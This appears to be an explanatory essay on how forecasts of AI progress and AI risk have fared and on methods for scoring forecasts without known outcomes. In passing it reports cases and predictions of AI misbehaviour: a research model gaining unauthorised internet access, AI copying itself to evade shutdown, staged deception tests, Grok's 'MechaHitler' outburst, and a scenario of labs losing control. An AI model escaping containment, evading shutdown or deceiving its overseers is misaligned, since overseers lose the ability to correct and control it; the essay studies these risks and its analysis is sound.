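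Suppose one school gives a milestone a 70% chance and its rival gives it 20%. If the milestone happens, the odds favouring the first school's theory over its rival's should rise by a factor of 3.5. A member of the rival school who had given the first school's theory a 10% chance of being right should then raise this to 28%. If the milestone does not happen, a member of the first school who was 90% confident in its theory should fall to 77%. Neither member has to abandon their theory, but each has committed to a specific change that others can check.

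An ordinary bet does not require the bettors to say in advance how much losing would change their views. Ehrlich paid Simon when metal prices fell but went on believing that resources were running out. A reputational bet would have required him to say in 1980 how much less worried he would be if he lost.

Researchers in other fields have agreed on joint tests. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two studies with 6,181 people that tested three rival hypotheses about political ideology and willingness to change beliefs in response to evidence. The researchers registered the studies in advance, which makes it harder to change a test after seeing the result. In a reputational bet, each side would also need to say how much the result would change its confidence.

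The AI collaboration came close to this, because its participants recorded what they would believe after each event. When the questions resolve, the Forecasting Research Institute can ask them for new estimates and compare these with what they recorded. Ambiguous wording could still give the losing side an excuse not to change its estimates. One reader of the Institute's announcement asked whether "evading deactivation" meant that an AI could start new copies of itself when someone shut one down, or that it could break into secure private computer clusters, which would be much harder.

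### Whether people can state conditional probabilities

All these methods assume that people know how they would respond to events that have not happened, and there is reason to doubt this. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about two growing AI disasters, their median estimate of catastrophe if these happened was 37%. The median fell to 17% when they spent an hour on a version with more detailed criteria, so disasters that had seemed to make catastrophe more likely now seemed to make it less likely. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Such disasters could show that AI is dangerous, but they could also frighten governments into acting, and people may think of only one of these effects at a time.

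People may also predict their own reactions badly. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would barely change their estimates, yet three lowered theirs during the project because of political attention to AI. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether anyone can make conditional forecasts of this kind accurately.

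*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, raises the more basic objection that a single probability is not always the best way to express uncertainty about AI risk, because most of that uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than randomness. If a die has a star on one side, and three other sides might or might not have one, the chance of rolling a star could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6. CSET would report both figures, calling the lower one "belief" and the higher one "plausibility".

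These are good reasons to distrust exact crux values, but anyone who uses milestones has to make conditional judgments. A person who says that a failed safety test "changes everything", or "proves nothing", is also making a claim about the chance of catastrophe given that result, but in a form that is harder to check. Asking for numbers can also expose mistakes. One sceptic, who had put the risk at 0.000001%, realised that they had perhaps a 50% chance of changing this estimate within seven years, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. The estimate was therefore too low, and the sceptic raised it tenfold.

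People may also know the direction of a change better than its size. All but one participant thought it would be a bad sign if an AI wrote and released better AI software without permission, and the other thought it would make no difference. A reader can use that agreement without trusting anyone's exact figures.

A forecaster who is unsure of the exact probabilities can still show that a milestone matters by giving ranges. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe between 5% and 40% if a milestone happens, and between 0.1% and 2% if it does not. Although wide, these ranges do not overlap, so the milestone clearly matters to that person's estimate. If the ranges were 1% to 40% and 0.1% to 20%, the person could not say with confidence that the milestone should raise the estimate at all, and it would be a poor choice for a bet.

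## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Enough AI milestones have resolved since 2021 to compare the forecasts of several kinds of forecaster with what happened. Most of the forecasts concern how quickly AI systems gain abilities and how quickly people start paying for them, while far fewer concern harm.

The most detailed forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, companies automate AI research during 2027 and then lose control of their systems. The scenario includes many numbers so that readers can check it against events as they happen.

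### AI 2027 against the calendar

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario with a "pace multiplier", which is 1 if progress is on schedule and 0.5 if it is half as fast. For example, if a test score takes nine months to rise by the amount the scenario predicted for six, the multiplier is 6/9, or 0.67.

The overall result for the 2025 predictions was about 65%. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that newer data suggested about 75%. A month later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%.

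In the scenario, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power to delay it somewhat further.

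| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start on its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

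The last row comes from Todd. Revenue exceeded the forecast in a scenario that many readers had dismissed as science fiction, while results on the coding benchmark fell well short of it.

The grade for a forecast of AI time horizons can depend heavily on which version of the forecast the grader uses. The time horizon here is METR's measure of the length of task, timed by how long a skilled person takes, at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the authors' 2025 model, which is a fair test of the model. But the graph they published with the scenario contained an error and showed a steeper curve. Progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve, which is the relevant comparison for judging what readers were shown.

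The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories such as benchmarks and revenue, which gave 58–66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which had grown roughly on schedule. They preferred the lower result because they considered computing power a weaker indicator of what AI can do.

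Authors who grade themselves decide which sentences count as predictions and which near misses to forgive. Here they published their spreadsheet and chose the less flattering average, so the headline figure shows little sign of bias. The qualitative grades, mostly "on pace", are harder to check. Outside graders disagreed with one another in 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* found progress about a month behind schedule, while *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) suggested that the delay might justify rewriting the story as "AI 2030".

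AI 2027 also gives no probabilities for most of its events, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. Todd points out that it described the course its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. They should therefore have expected a multiplier a little below 1.

### The scenario written in 2021

Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on an earlier essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of his predictions for the first three years.

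| Year predicted | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

More than half of Kokotajlo's predictions were right, although the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The evaluation rates his technical predictions as more accurate than his social ones, and finds that he, if anything, underestimated AI. He correctly predicted that AI companies would earn enough to recover their training costs within a year or so. He was wrong that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 and that new factories would end the chip shortage.

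The grader spent about an hour scoring the predictions, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027. So the evaluation is only partly independent, and a stricter judge might have marked some of the vaguer predictions as untestable.

Kokotajlo's forecasts for the later years were also fairly accurate. For 2025, he expected developers to care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work for longer before answering, which is close to what happened. He expected the AI assistant to arrive in 2026. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he conceded that he had been wrong to think developers would build it by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. He had also predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users, and the real number is over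 a billion.

Admirers sometimes overstate this record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right" before listing several exceptions. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, also helped write AI 2027.

A selection problem of the kind Denrell and Fang described also applies here. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and whoever came closest would look prophetic five years later. AI 2027 is a fairer test, because readers had singled out Kokotajlo before its predictions resolved. The pace of progress it predicted has been too fast by 10–30%, but that is still closer than nearly all the forecasters who expected slower progress.

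Collier asked how much the 2021 essay should raise a reader's trust in AI 2027. Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." The newer scenario covers fewer years but more technological change, including an unprecedented explosion of AI research done by AI. He agreed that each added layer of speculation makes a scenario less likely.

### What the panels expected

Scenarios come from a few people with strong views. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2025, surveys a much broader group every month: computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts are far more modest than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent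 superintelligence. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

In a smaller survey around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people what AI would achieve in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents as mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. The table shows some of their median forecasts alongside some from LEAP that Todd and the Forecasting Research Institute have compared with outcomes.

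| Measure and date | Who | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | AI Digest | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | AI Digest | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most LEAP forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
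| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most LEAP forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours by April |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

Nearly every error in the table is an underestimate of progress. Todd finds that the general public and the superforecasters both underestimated progress more than the experts did. Todd's own LEAP forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most, at 32% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94% by September.

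According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to reach 33% on the hardest problems in a programming test by the end of 2030, and an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. But a commenter pointed out that the test then had only 15 such problems, so each extra solution adds almost seven percentage points. Earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three, while the new model solved five. That is real progress, but comparing its 33% with a single earlier model's 7% exaggerates it.

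Todd gives two reasons for predicting slower progress than occurred. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. While scores are low they tend to multiply, so a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise and expects another two points will guess far too low. A single result can also move forecasts strongly. Among the forecasters of 2025, those who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24% on FrontierMath, guessed far too low, while those who answered afterwards guessed slightly too high.

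Forecasts by people who work close to the technology can also seem too conservative within weeks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who came third in the AI Digest survey, made predictions for the year. A month later, she wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her software engineering predictions already seemed much too conservative.

Forecasts of AI capability have been too low, but this does not show whose worldview is right. About half of the people in the AI Digest survey expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. They predicted benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected this later, though the difference could easily be chance. A person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of when AI will replace workers.

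Participants could also give 80% ranges, which contained the true value 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% of the time for revenue. They seem to have judged their uncertainty well for test scores, which they could follow every month, but to have been overconfident about revenue.

### Thirty years in less than two

The largest recorded miss concerns mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences were asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as one of the seven Millennium Problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, AI solved the Millennium Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By October it had also solved hundreds of other open problems, and in November it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

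A median date makes this error look slightly worse than it was. It means that the typical researcher saw a 50% chance by 2054, and some of that chance fell in the early years. If it was spread evenly, with the same risk of a solution each year, the chance by the end of 2027 was

1 − 0.5^(3/30) = 6.7%

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts a similar question in August and September 2025, and counted AI that "substantially" assists as well as AI that solves a problem alone. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The outcome badly surprised both the LEAP experts and the earlier researchers. It favors the LEAP experts by a factor of only about 1.5 (10/6.7), even though their median in the 2030s sounds far more sensible today than one in 2054. Someone who had said 50% by 2027 would have beaten the LEAP experts by a factor of five, but hardly anyone gave a figure that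 high, and Todd had said 7%.

The wording of the question also matters. In mid-2026, the median forecast from 17 people on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. The question requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so part of the expected delay was the time mathematicians take to referee papers.

AI researchers have forecast better in the past. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed in 2023 a 2016 survey in which 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged that as a group they had been "just right". A judge who relied on that verdict would have trusted the 2054 estimate too much. The researchers' methods may have been no worse in 2024 than in 2016, but the field had begun to move faster, and a judge could not have foreseen that from a good record set during a period of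 steady progress.

### Company leaders and sceptics

Company leaders have erred in the opposite direction. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and marked only one correct. The correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The table lists the other four alongside three dated or testable claims by people who expected less of AI.

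| Forecaster | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI will make radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei | AI will write 90% of code in 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI agents will join the workforce in 2025 | Missed |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | A 2025 forecast of AI's coming success in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | Wrong by September 2026 |
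| Nate Silver, statistician | AI will need 10–15 years to match top human forecasters | Near parity by mid-2026 |
| Jessica Taylor, AI researcher | In 2025 AI will still fail some word puzzles that are easy for people | Wrong, by Taylor's own verdict |

If we read each confident prediction as 90% and each confident denial as 10%, a clear miss of either kind gets a Brier score of 0.81. By that standard, neither group in the table did well.

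How late or how wrong each claim was still matters to someone using it to plan. Todd finds that readers would have done pretty well if they had allowed six to 18 months for whatever company leaders promised within six months. The prediction about radiologists was much further off, already five years overdue when the Ledger graded it. Kokotajlo told Collier that Amodei and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected artificial general intelligence by now, but far more people had dismissed it as science fiction.

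The sceptics' errors were mostly larger. Marcus ridiculed a forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that came true within about 14 months. Silver's estimate came from a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one to two years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. Cowen's estimate looks about right, since Wilson reports that a team of professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by only 1.25 points per question in spring 2026, before the near-tie that summer. De Neufville also doubted in 2025 that language models could compete with the best people, but wrote a year later that the doubt was no longer justified.

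These seven claims are not a fair sample of either group. The Ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, and all five that it has settled are predictions that AI would achieve something remarkable by a certain date. Someone who predicted that 2025 would be an ordinary year is unlikely to be on the list, so the low success rate partly reflects how the predictions were chosen. The sceptics' record is skewed in a similar way, because people remember their failures but rarely quote a sceptic who correctly expected a product to disappoint.

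Graders can also interpret the same event differently. The Ledger marks Altman's claim about agents in the workforce as a miss, but Lifland and Kokotajlo rated AI 2027's similar prediction, that AI systems would function more like employees in 2025, as fairly accurate. Both verdicts are defensible, because companies did use coding agents heavily but few people would have called them colleagues. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, handles such cases sensibly by judging what a careful reader would have taken the claim to mean at the time, not the most defensible meaning the author could retreat to later.

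Sceptics have a better record on the wider economy. Most forecasters, including Todd and Kokotajlo, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026, and Todd reports that none had appeared by October. People who expected AI agents to transform work in 2025 were too early. But AI companies' revenue grew much faster than almost anyone predicted. This could happen without a large effect on GDP because $100 billion a year is only about a third of 1% of American GDP. Neither measure alone is enough to settle the argument about AI's "real-world impact".

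### Forecasts of danger

All the forecasts scored so far in this comparison concern AI's capabilities or their commercial value. Few people made clear enough predictions to score about danger milestones, meaning an AI system deceiving the people in charge of it, escaping its developer's control, or causing large-scale harm. Some of those who did predicted that none of these would happen.

| Prediction | Kind of danger | Result |
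|---|---|---|
| From 2024, AI propaganda grows sharply and helps to split the internet by ideology (Kokotajlo, 2021) | Harm at scale | Mostly did not happen |
| In 2025, researchers stage situations in which AI could gain by treachery, and argue over confusing results (Kokotajlo, 2021) | Deception in tests | Happened |
| In late 2025, no unprompted outburst by a public chatbot is as extreme as those of 2023–24 (AI 2027) | Misbehaviour in use | Disputed |
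| In 2025, OpenAI raises its risk ratings for hacking (60%), autonomy (65%) and weapons such as biological ones (30%) (AI Digest survey) | Dangerous abilities | All three happened |

The third prediction is disputed because in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo are unsure whether this counts as a counterexample, since users had provoked some of the behaviour.

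Only the last row has probabilities. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Three questions are too few to condemn the forecasters, but they did much worse here than on FrontierMath, where their forecast was nearly perfect. Their worst answer was on weapons. Many doubted that AI could give useful help to people with only basic training, and Epoch AI mentions a separate study in which superforecasters and biology experts made the same mistake.

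Even these three questions measure danger indirectly. OpenAI writes the definitions, runs the tests and decides when to raise a rating. It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the question about it could resolve. A high rating also means a system could help someone do harm, not that anyone has been harmed.

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay shows that a forecast's wording can make it hard to grade. He predicted that in 2024 "The AIs don't do any clever deceptions of humans", so there would be no obvious warning signs. A grader has to decide whether a deception in a staged experiment counts and how clever it must be. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* similarly complained that, until something goes badly wrong, nobody can grade the newer scenario's claim that a model is "aligned", meaning that it reliably has the goals its developers intended.

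In September 2026 an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, a small loss of containment. According to AI Forecast Ledger, the company said in October that it no longer trains its frontier models on the live internet, citing "significant risks". The AI Digest survey had asked its 421 forecasters about OpenAI's autonomy rating but not whether a system would escape containment, so the incident can't be used to score them.

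The adversarial collaboration's best crux, whether evaluators will find that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown, is a better question but is still open. The concerned group put the probability at 25% and the sceptics put it at 1%, so such a finding would favor the concerned group by a factor of 25. If evaluators do not find this, the result will favor the sceptics by a factor of about 1.3 (0.99/0.75).

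Until more such questions resolve, readers have to use forecasters' records on the pace of AI progress as a poor substitute for records on danger. Suppose these records raise a reader's confidence that one forecaster is the better judge of progress from 50% to 90%. The reader thinks there is a 30% chance that whoever judges progress better also judges danger better, and that otherwise the record on progress is irrelevant. The reader's confidence that this forecaster is the better judge of danger should then rise only to 62% (0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50%).

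Panels have underestimated progress in AI capabilities for several years, so a reader can reasonably adjust the panels' next forecast upwards. A reader can also reasonably move company leaders' predicted dates a year or so later. The few scored forecasts of danger allow no such correction, because Kokotajlo overestimated the harm from propaganda while the AI Digest's forecasters underestimated progress towards AI that could help with biological weapons.

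## Experiments in scoring forecasts without waiting for the outcome

Researchers can score few forecasts about danger from AI yet, so some score forecasters against one another instead. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose the method that the XPT later used for its long-range questions. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer the prediction is. The organiser can calculate the scores as soon as both teams have answered.

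Karger and colleagues give an example of why honest work can be the best strategy. Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say zero, nobody gains by changing their answer alone, and the same is true if all three say 500 million. But suppose Anna always does the serious modelling, and the other two know that someone in the group does. Then only 500 million can win, and Bob and Charlie have to do the modelling to find it.

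The example assumes that careful people will all arrive at the same number. That is reasonable for next month's oil price, but superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT still disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI after months of discussion.

A forecaster may also know something the other team does not, and would then score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.5% (0.9^50). However, someone who finds it moves the team's median only by persuading many teammates.

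### Tests on oil prices and Covid-19

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the oil price, Covid-19 cases in New York and the temperature in Sydney. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained in three randomly assigned groups. One group competed on accuracy for five $100 prizes. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, a lottery decided the winners.

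The table gives each group's median error, measured against the control group's average in standard deviations. More negative figures are better.

| Group | People | Error in best estimates | Error over the whole range given | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Rewarded for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
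| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

People rewarded for matching the superforecasters gave best estimates as accurate as those of people rewarded for being right. Their estimates across the whole range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, were slightly less accurate. Both groups were more accurate than the control group.

Participants in the experiment predicted the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, so it did not test two similar groups predicting each other. The instructions said that superforecasters were known to be very accurate, and that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that participants therefore had more reason to be honest than if they had been predicting people no better than themselves. The panel was more accurate than the participants on these questions,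 which made it a good substitute for the truth, but nobody knows whether it would be for human extinction.

In a second experiment, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under 13 different policies. Nobody can observe the effect of a policy that a government never adopts, so each team's bonuses depended on the other team's median estimate. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Later research supported their view that contact tracing and bans on only the largest gatherings were among the weaker measures. But they rated a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

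The forecasters also predicted total deaths, which could later be checked against the outcome. Their median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and they gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. By late September, nearly 317,000 people had died that year. The forecasters had agreed closely about the policies but still shared a large error about total deaths.

Most participants seem to have been honest. In an anonymous survey, 12 of 19 said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, usually not very different. Four people said they had thought the other team might be biased.

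Lehmann describes a study by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues that is more relevant to catastrophes because it tested forecasts of unlikely events. Compared with offering no reward for accuracy, scoring people against the group's combined forecast improved their accuracy about as much as using the Brier score did.

### Truth serums and peer prediction

Reciprocal scoring belongs to a family of methods for questions whose answers nobody can check. One of the best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

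score = ln(share giving your answer ÷ predicted share) + sum over all answers of [actual share × ln(your predicted share ÷ actual share)]

The "predicted share" in the first part is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The second part rewards accurate predictions of other people's answers. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose many experts examine an AI system and say whether they saw a warning sign. If the system is dangerous, 60% of them see one, and if it is safe, 20% do. They all start out thinking the two cases are equally likely. An expert who sees the sign then puts the chance of danger at 75%, and so expects 50% of the others to have seen it too. An expert who does not see it puts the chance of danger at 33%, and expects 33% of the others to have seen it.

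If the system is dangerous and everyone is honest, 60% say "yes", while the geometric mean of the predictions is 42.5%. A "yes" therefore earns ln(0.60/0.425), or 0.34. The table gives the first part of the score for each case, followed by what each expert should expect.

| | Say "yes" | Say "no" |
|---|---|---|
| System is dangerous | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| System is safe | −0.59 | 0.24 |
| Expected by an expert who saw the sign | 0.11 | −0.19 |
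| Expected by an expert who did not | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of expert score better by telling the truth. An expert who has seen the sign takes this as evidence that others have seen it too, and so expects more "yes" answers than the group as a whole predicts.

Truth-telling is an equilibrium here, meaning it is each person's best strategy as long as everyone else is honest. The proof also requires a large group of people who start from the same beliefs and draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. People who disagree about AI risk rarely meet those conditions, since many have read the same arguments and differ on how convincing they are.

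In most experiments, researchers told participants that truthful answers would earn the most but did not explain the scoring, so the results test that promise more than the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works. In one experiment, people who faced a real choice gave away 44% of their earnings. People answering hypothetically said they would give 77%, but those who had been told that honesty would pay said 47%.

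The formula produced strange results when researchers used it to score long-term energy forecasts. Experts who expected a price rise of 11–25% or more than 50% scored well, but those who expected 26–50% got a negative score. Lehmann takes this as a sign that the method's assumptions had failed.

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, asks people only for their own answers. The organiser works out what each answer implies about the answer of another, randomly chosen participant, and scores that prediction with a proper scoring rule. For example, a "yes" might count as a 50% forecast that the other participant also says "yes", and a "no" as a 33% forecast. This works with as few as three people. But the organiser must know what everyone believed at the start and how the evidence should change those beliefs, and nobody knows this for AI risk.

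### A market that settles itself

An ordinary prediction market pays traders according to what happened. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with the report of the last trader. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own probability. After each report, the market closes with some fixed probability. The last few traders receive a flat fee, and everyone else receives

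payment = r × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

where p is the previous trader's probability, q is the trader's own and r is the final one. Suppose a trader raises the probability from 10% to 20%. If the market closes at 30%, the trader earns 0.13, and if it closes at 10%, the trader loses 0.04.

The final trader has seen every earlier forecast, and so should know more than any previous trader. Srinivasan and colleagues pay the last few traders a flat fee because they could otherwise profit by misleading the final trader. Earlier traders can expect enough new information to follow to correct a false report.

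Truth-telling is an equilibrium if traders are rational, are indifferent to risk, start from the same beliefs and know all this about one another. Their information must also be independent given the outcome, and the market needs enough informed traders. The independence requirement is a problem for AI risk. Twenty traders who have read the same report together know little more than one of them does, and if they misread it in the same way, the final price will reflect their error.

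Experiments on simpler self-resolving markets have been encouraging but weak. In one, participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and the self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one. Lehmann notes that very few participants passed a test of the rules, so they may not have noticed how the two markets differed. In a smaller experiment with 78 people, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, but on yes-or-no questions none of the self-resolving markets beat chance.

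### Low risk estimates from the best predictors of opinion

In the XPT, participants gave their own long-range forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The Forecasting Research Institute found that those who predicted others' views best gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Hadshar compares the median forecasts of the best fifth with those of everyone in the same group.

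| Forecasters | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best fifth (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Best fifth (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

The differences are even larger between the best and worst predictors of others' views. For extinction from any cause, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports estimates of 0.4% from the best fifth of superforecasters and 7% from the worst fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors plausibly also understood their opponents' arguments best.

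That is possible, but people also tend to assume that others think as they do, and this alone would give worried people poor scores. Suppose the median forecast is 1%, and everyone guesses that it is halfway, on a log scale, between its actual value and their own forecast. Someone who believes 20% will guess 4.5%, which is 3.5 percentage points too high. Someone who believes 0.05% will guess 0.22%, only 0.8 points too low. If the organiser measures errors in percentage points, the worried person does much worse, whoever is right about the risk. Karger and colleagues found that the XPT participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, which fits this explanation.

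Familiarity may matter too. Superforecasters predicted opinions better than experts did, but only because they were better at predicting the opinions of other superforecasters. The two groups predicted experts' opinions about equally well. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

The superforecasters' advantage in predicting opinions did not extend to predicting events. The experts matched them on the questions resolved so far and did better on AI progress. Hadshar cites evidence that people who predict opinions well also tend to make better short-range forecasts. But in the XPT, short-range accuracy was unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk, so it gives no separate reason to prefer the low estimates.

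Worried people who had counted widespread agreement as support for their view should be less confident after seeing these results, because fewer people agreed with them than they thought.

### When agreeing pays better than being right

John Maynard Keynes described the basic problem in 1936. He imagined a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers find prettiest, so nobody has a reason to pick their own favourite.

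Suppose a published forecast says that an epidemic will kill 100,000 people. One forecaster's private research suggests 200,000, and she trusts the two sources equally, so her honest estimate is 150,000. She expects the other forecasters' research to suggest about 150,000 on average. If they also average their research with the published figure, they will report about 125,000, so that is her best answer. But if they reason as she does, they will report less, and her best answer falls to 112,500. If everyone keeps reasoning this way, they all report 100,000, and the organiser learns nothing beyond the published forecast. Forecasters who also care about being right will report more than 100,000.

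People can also gain by agreeing on a lie. In the warning-sign example, an expert who honestly says "yes" under peer prediction expects a Brier score of 0.25, and one who honestly says "no" expects 0.22. If everyone says "no" regardless of what they saw, each gets a better score, 0.11. When researchers had people play a simple peer-prediction game many times, the players soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more. Lehmann reports that people on a fixed fee were more truthful. However, the game made cheating unusually easy and telling the truth took no effort, which gave the fixed fee an advantage it might not have in real forecasting.

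Scoring forecasts by their distance from the group's median penalises a lone dissenter even if nobody cheats. The XPT's superforecasters gave AI a median 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad. If a participant had said 60% and the organisers had scored that question by squared distance from the superforecasters' median, the participant's penalty would have been 0.33, while anyone who copied the median would have had none. When AI reached that level in 2025, the dissenter's Brier score would have been 0.16, better than the copier's 0.95.

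The XPT reduced this problem by asking participants separately for their own forecasts and for their predictions of other people's forecasts. Someone who disagreed with the group could then answer both questions honestly. But for events after 2030, the score depended only on the predictions of other people's forecasts, so participants had no direct financial reason to work hard on their own.

### Proposed remedies

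Reciprocal scoring depends heavily on who takes part. Karger and colleagues recommend recruiting people who care about their reputation for accuracy, keeping each team's membership secret from the other teams, and using more than two teams. These precautions make cheating harder but don't correct honest errors that all the participants share.

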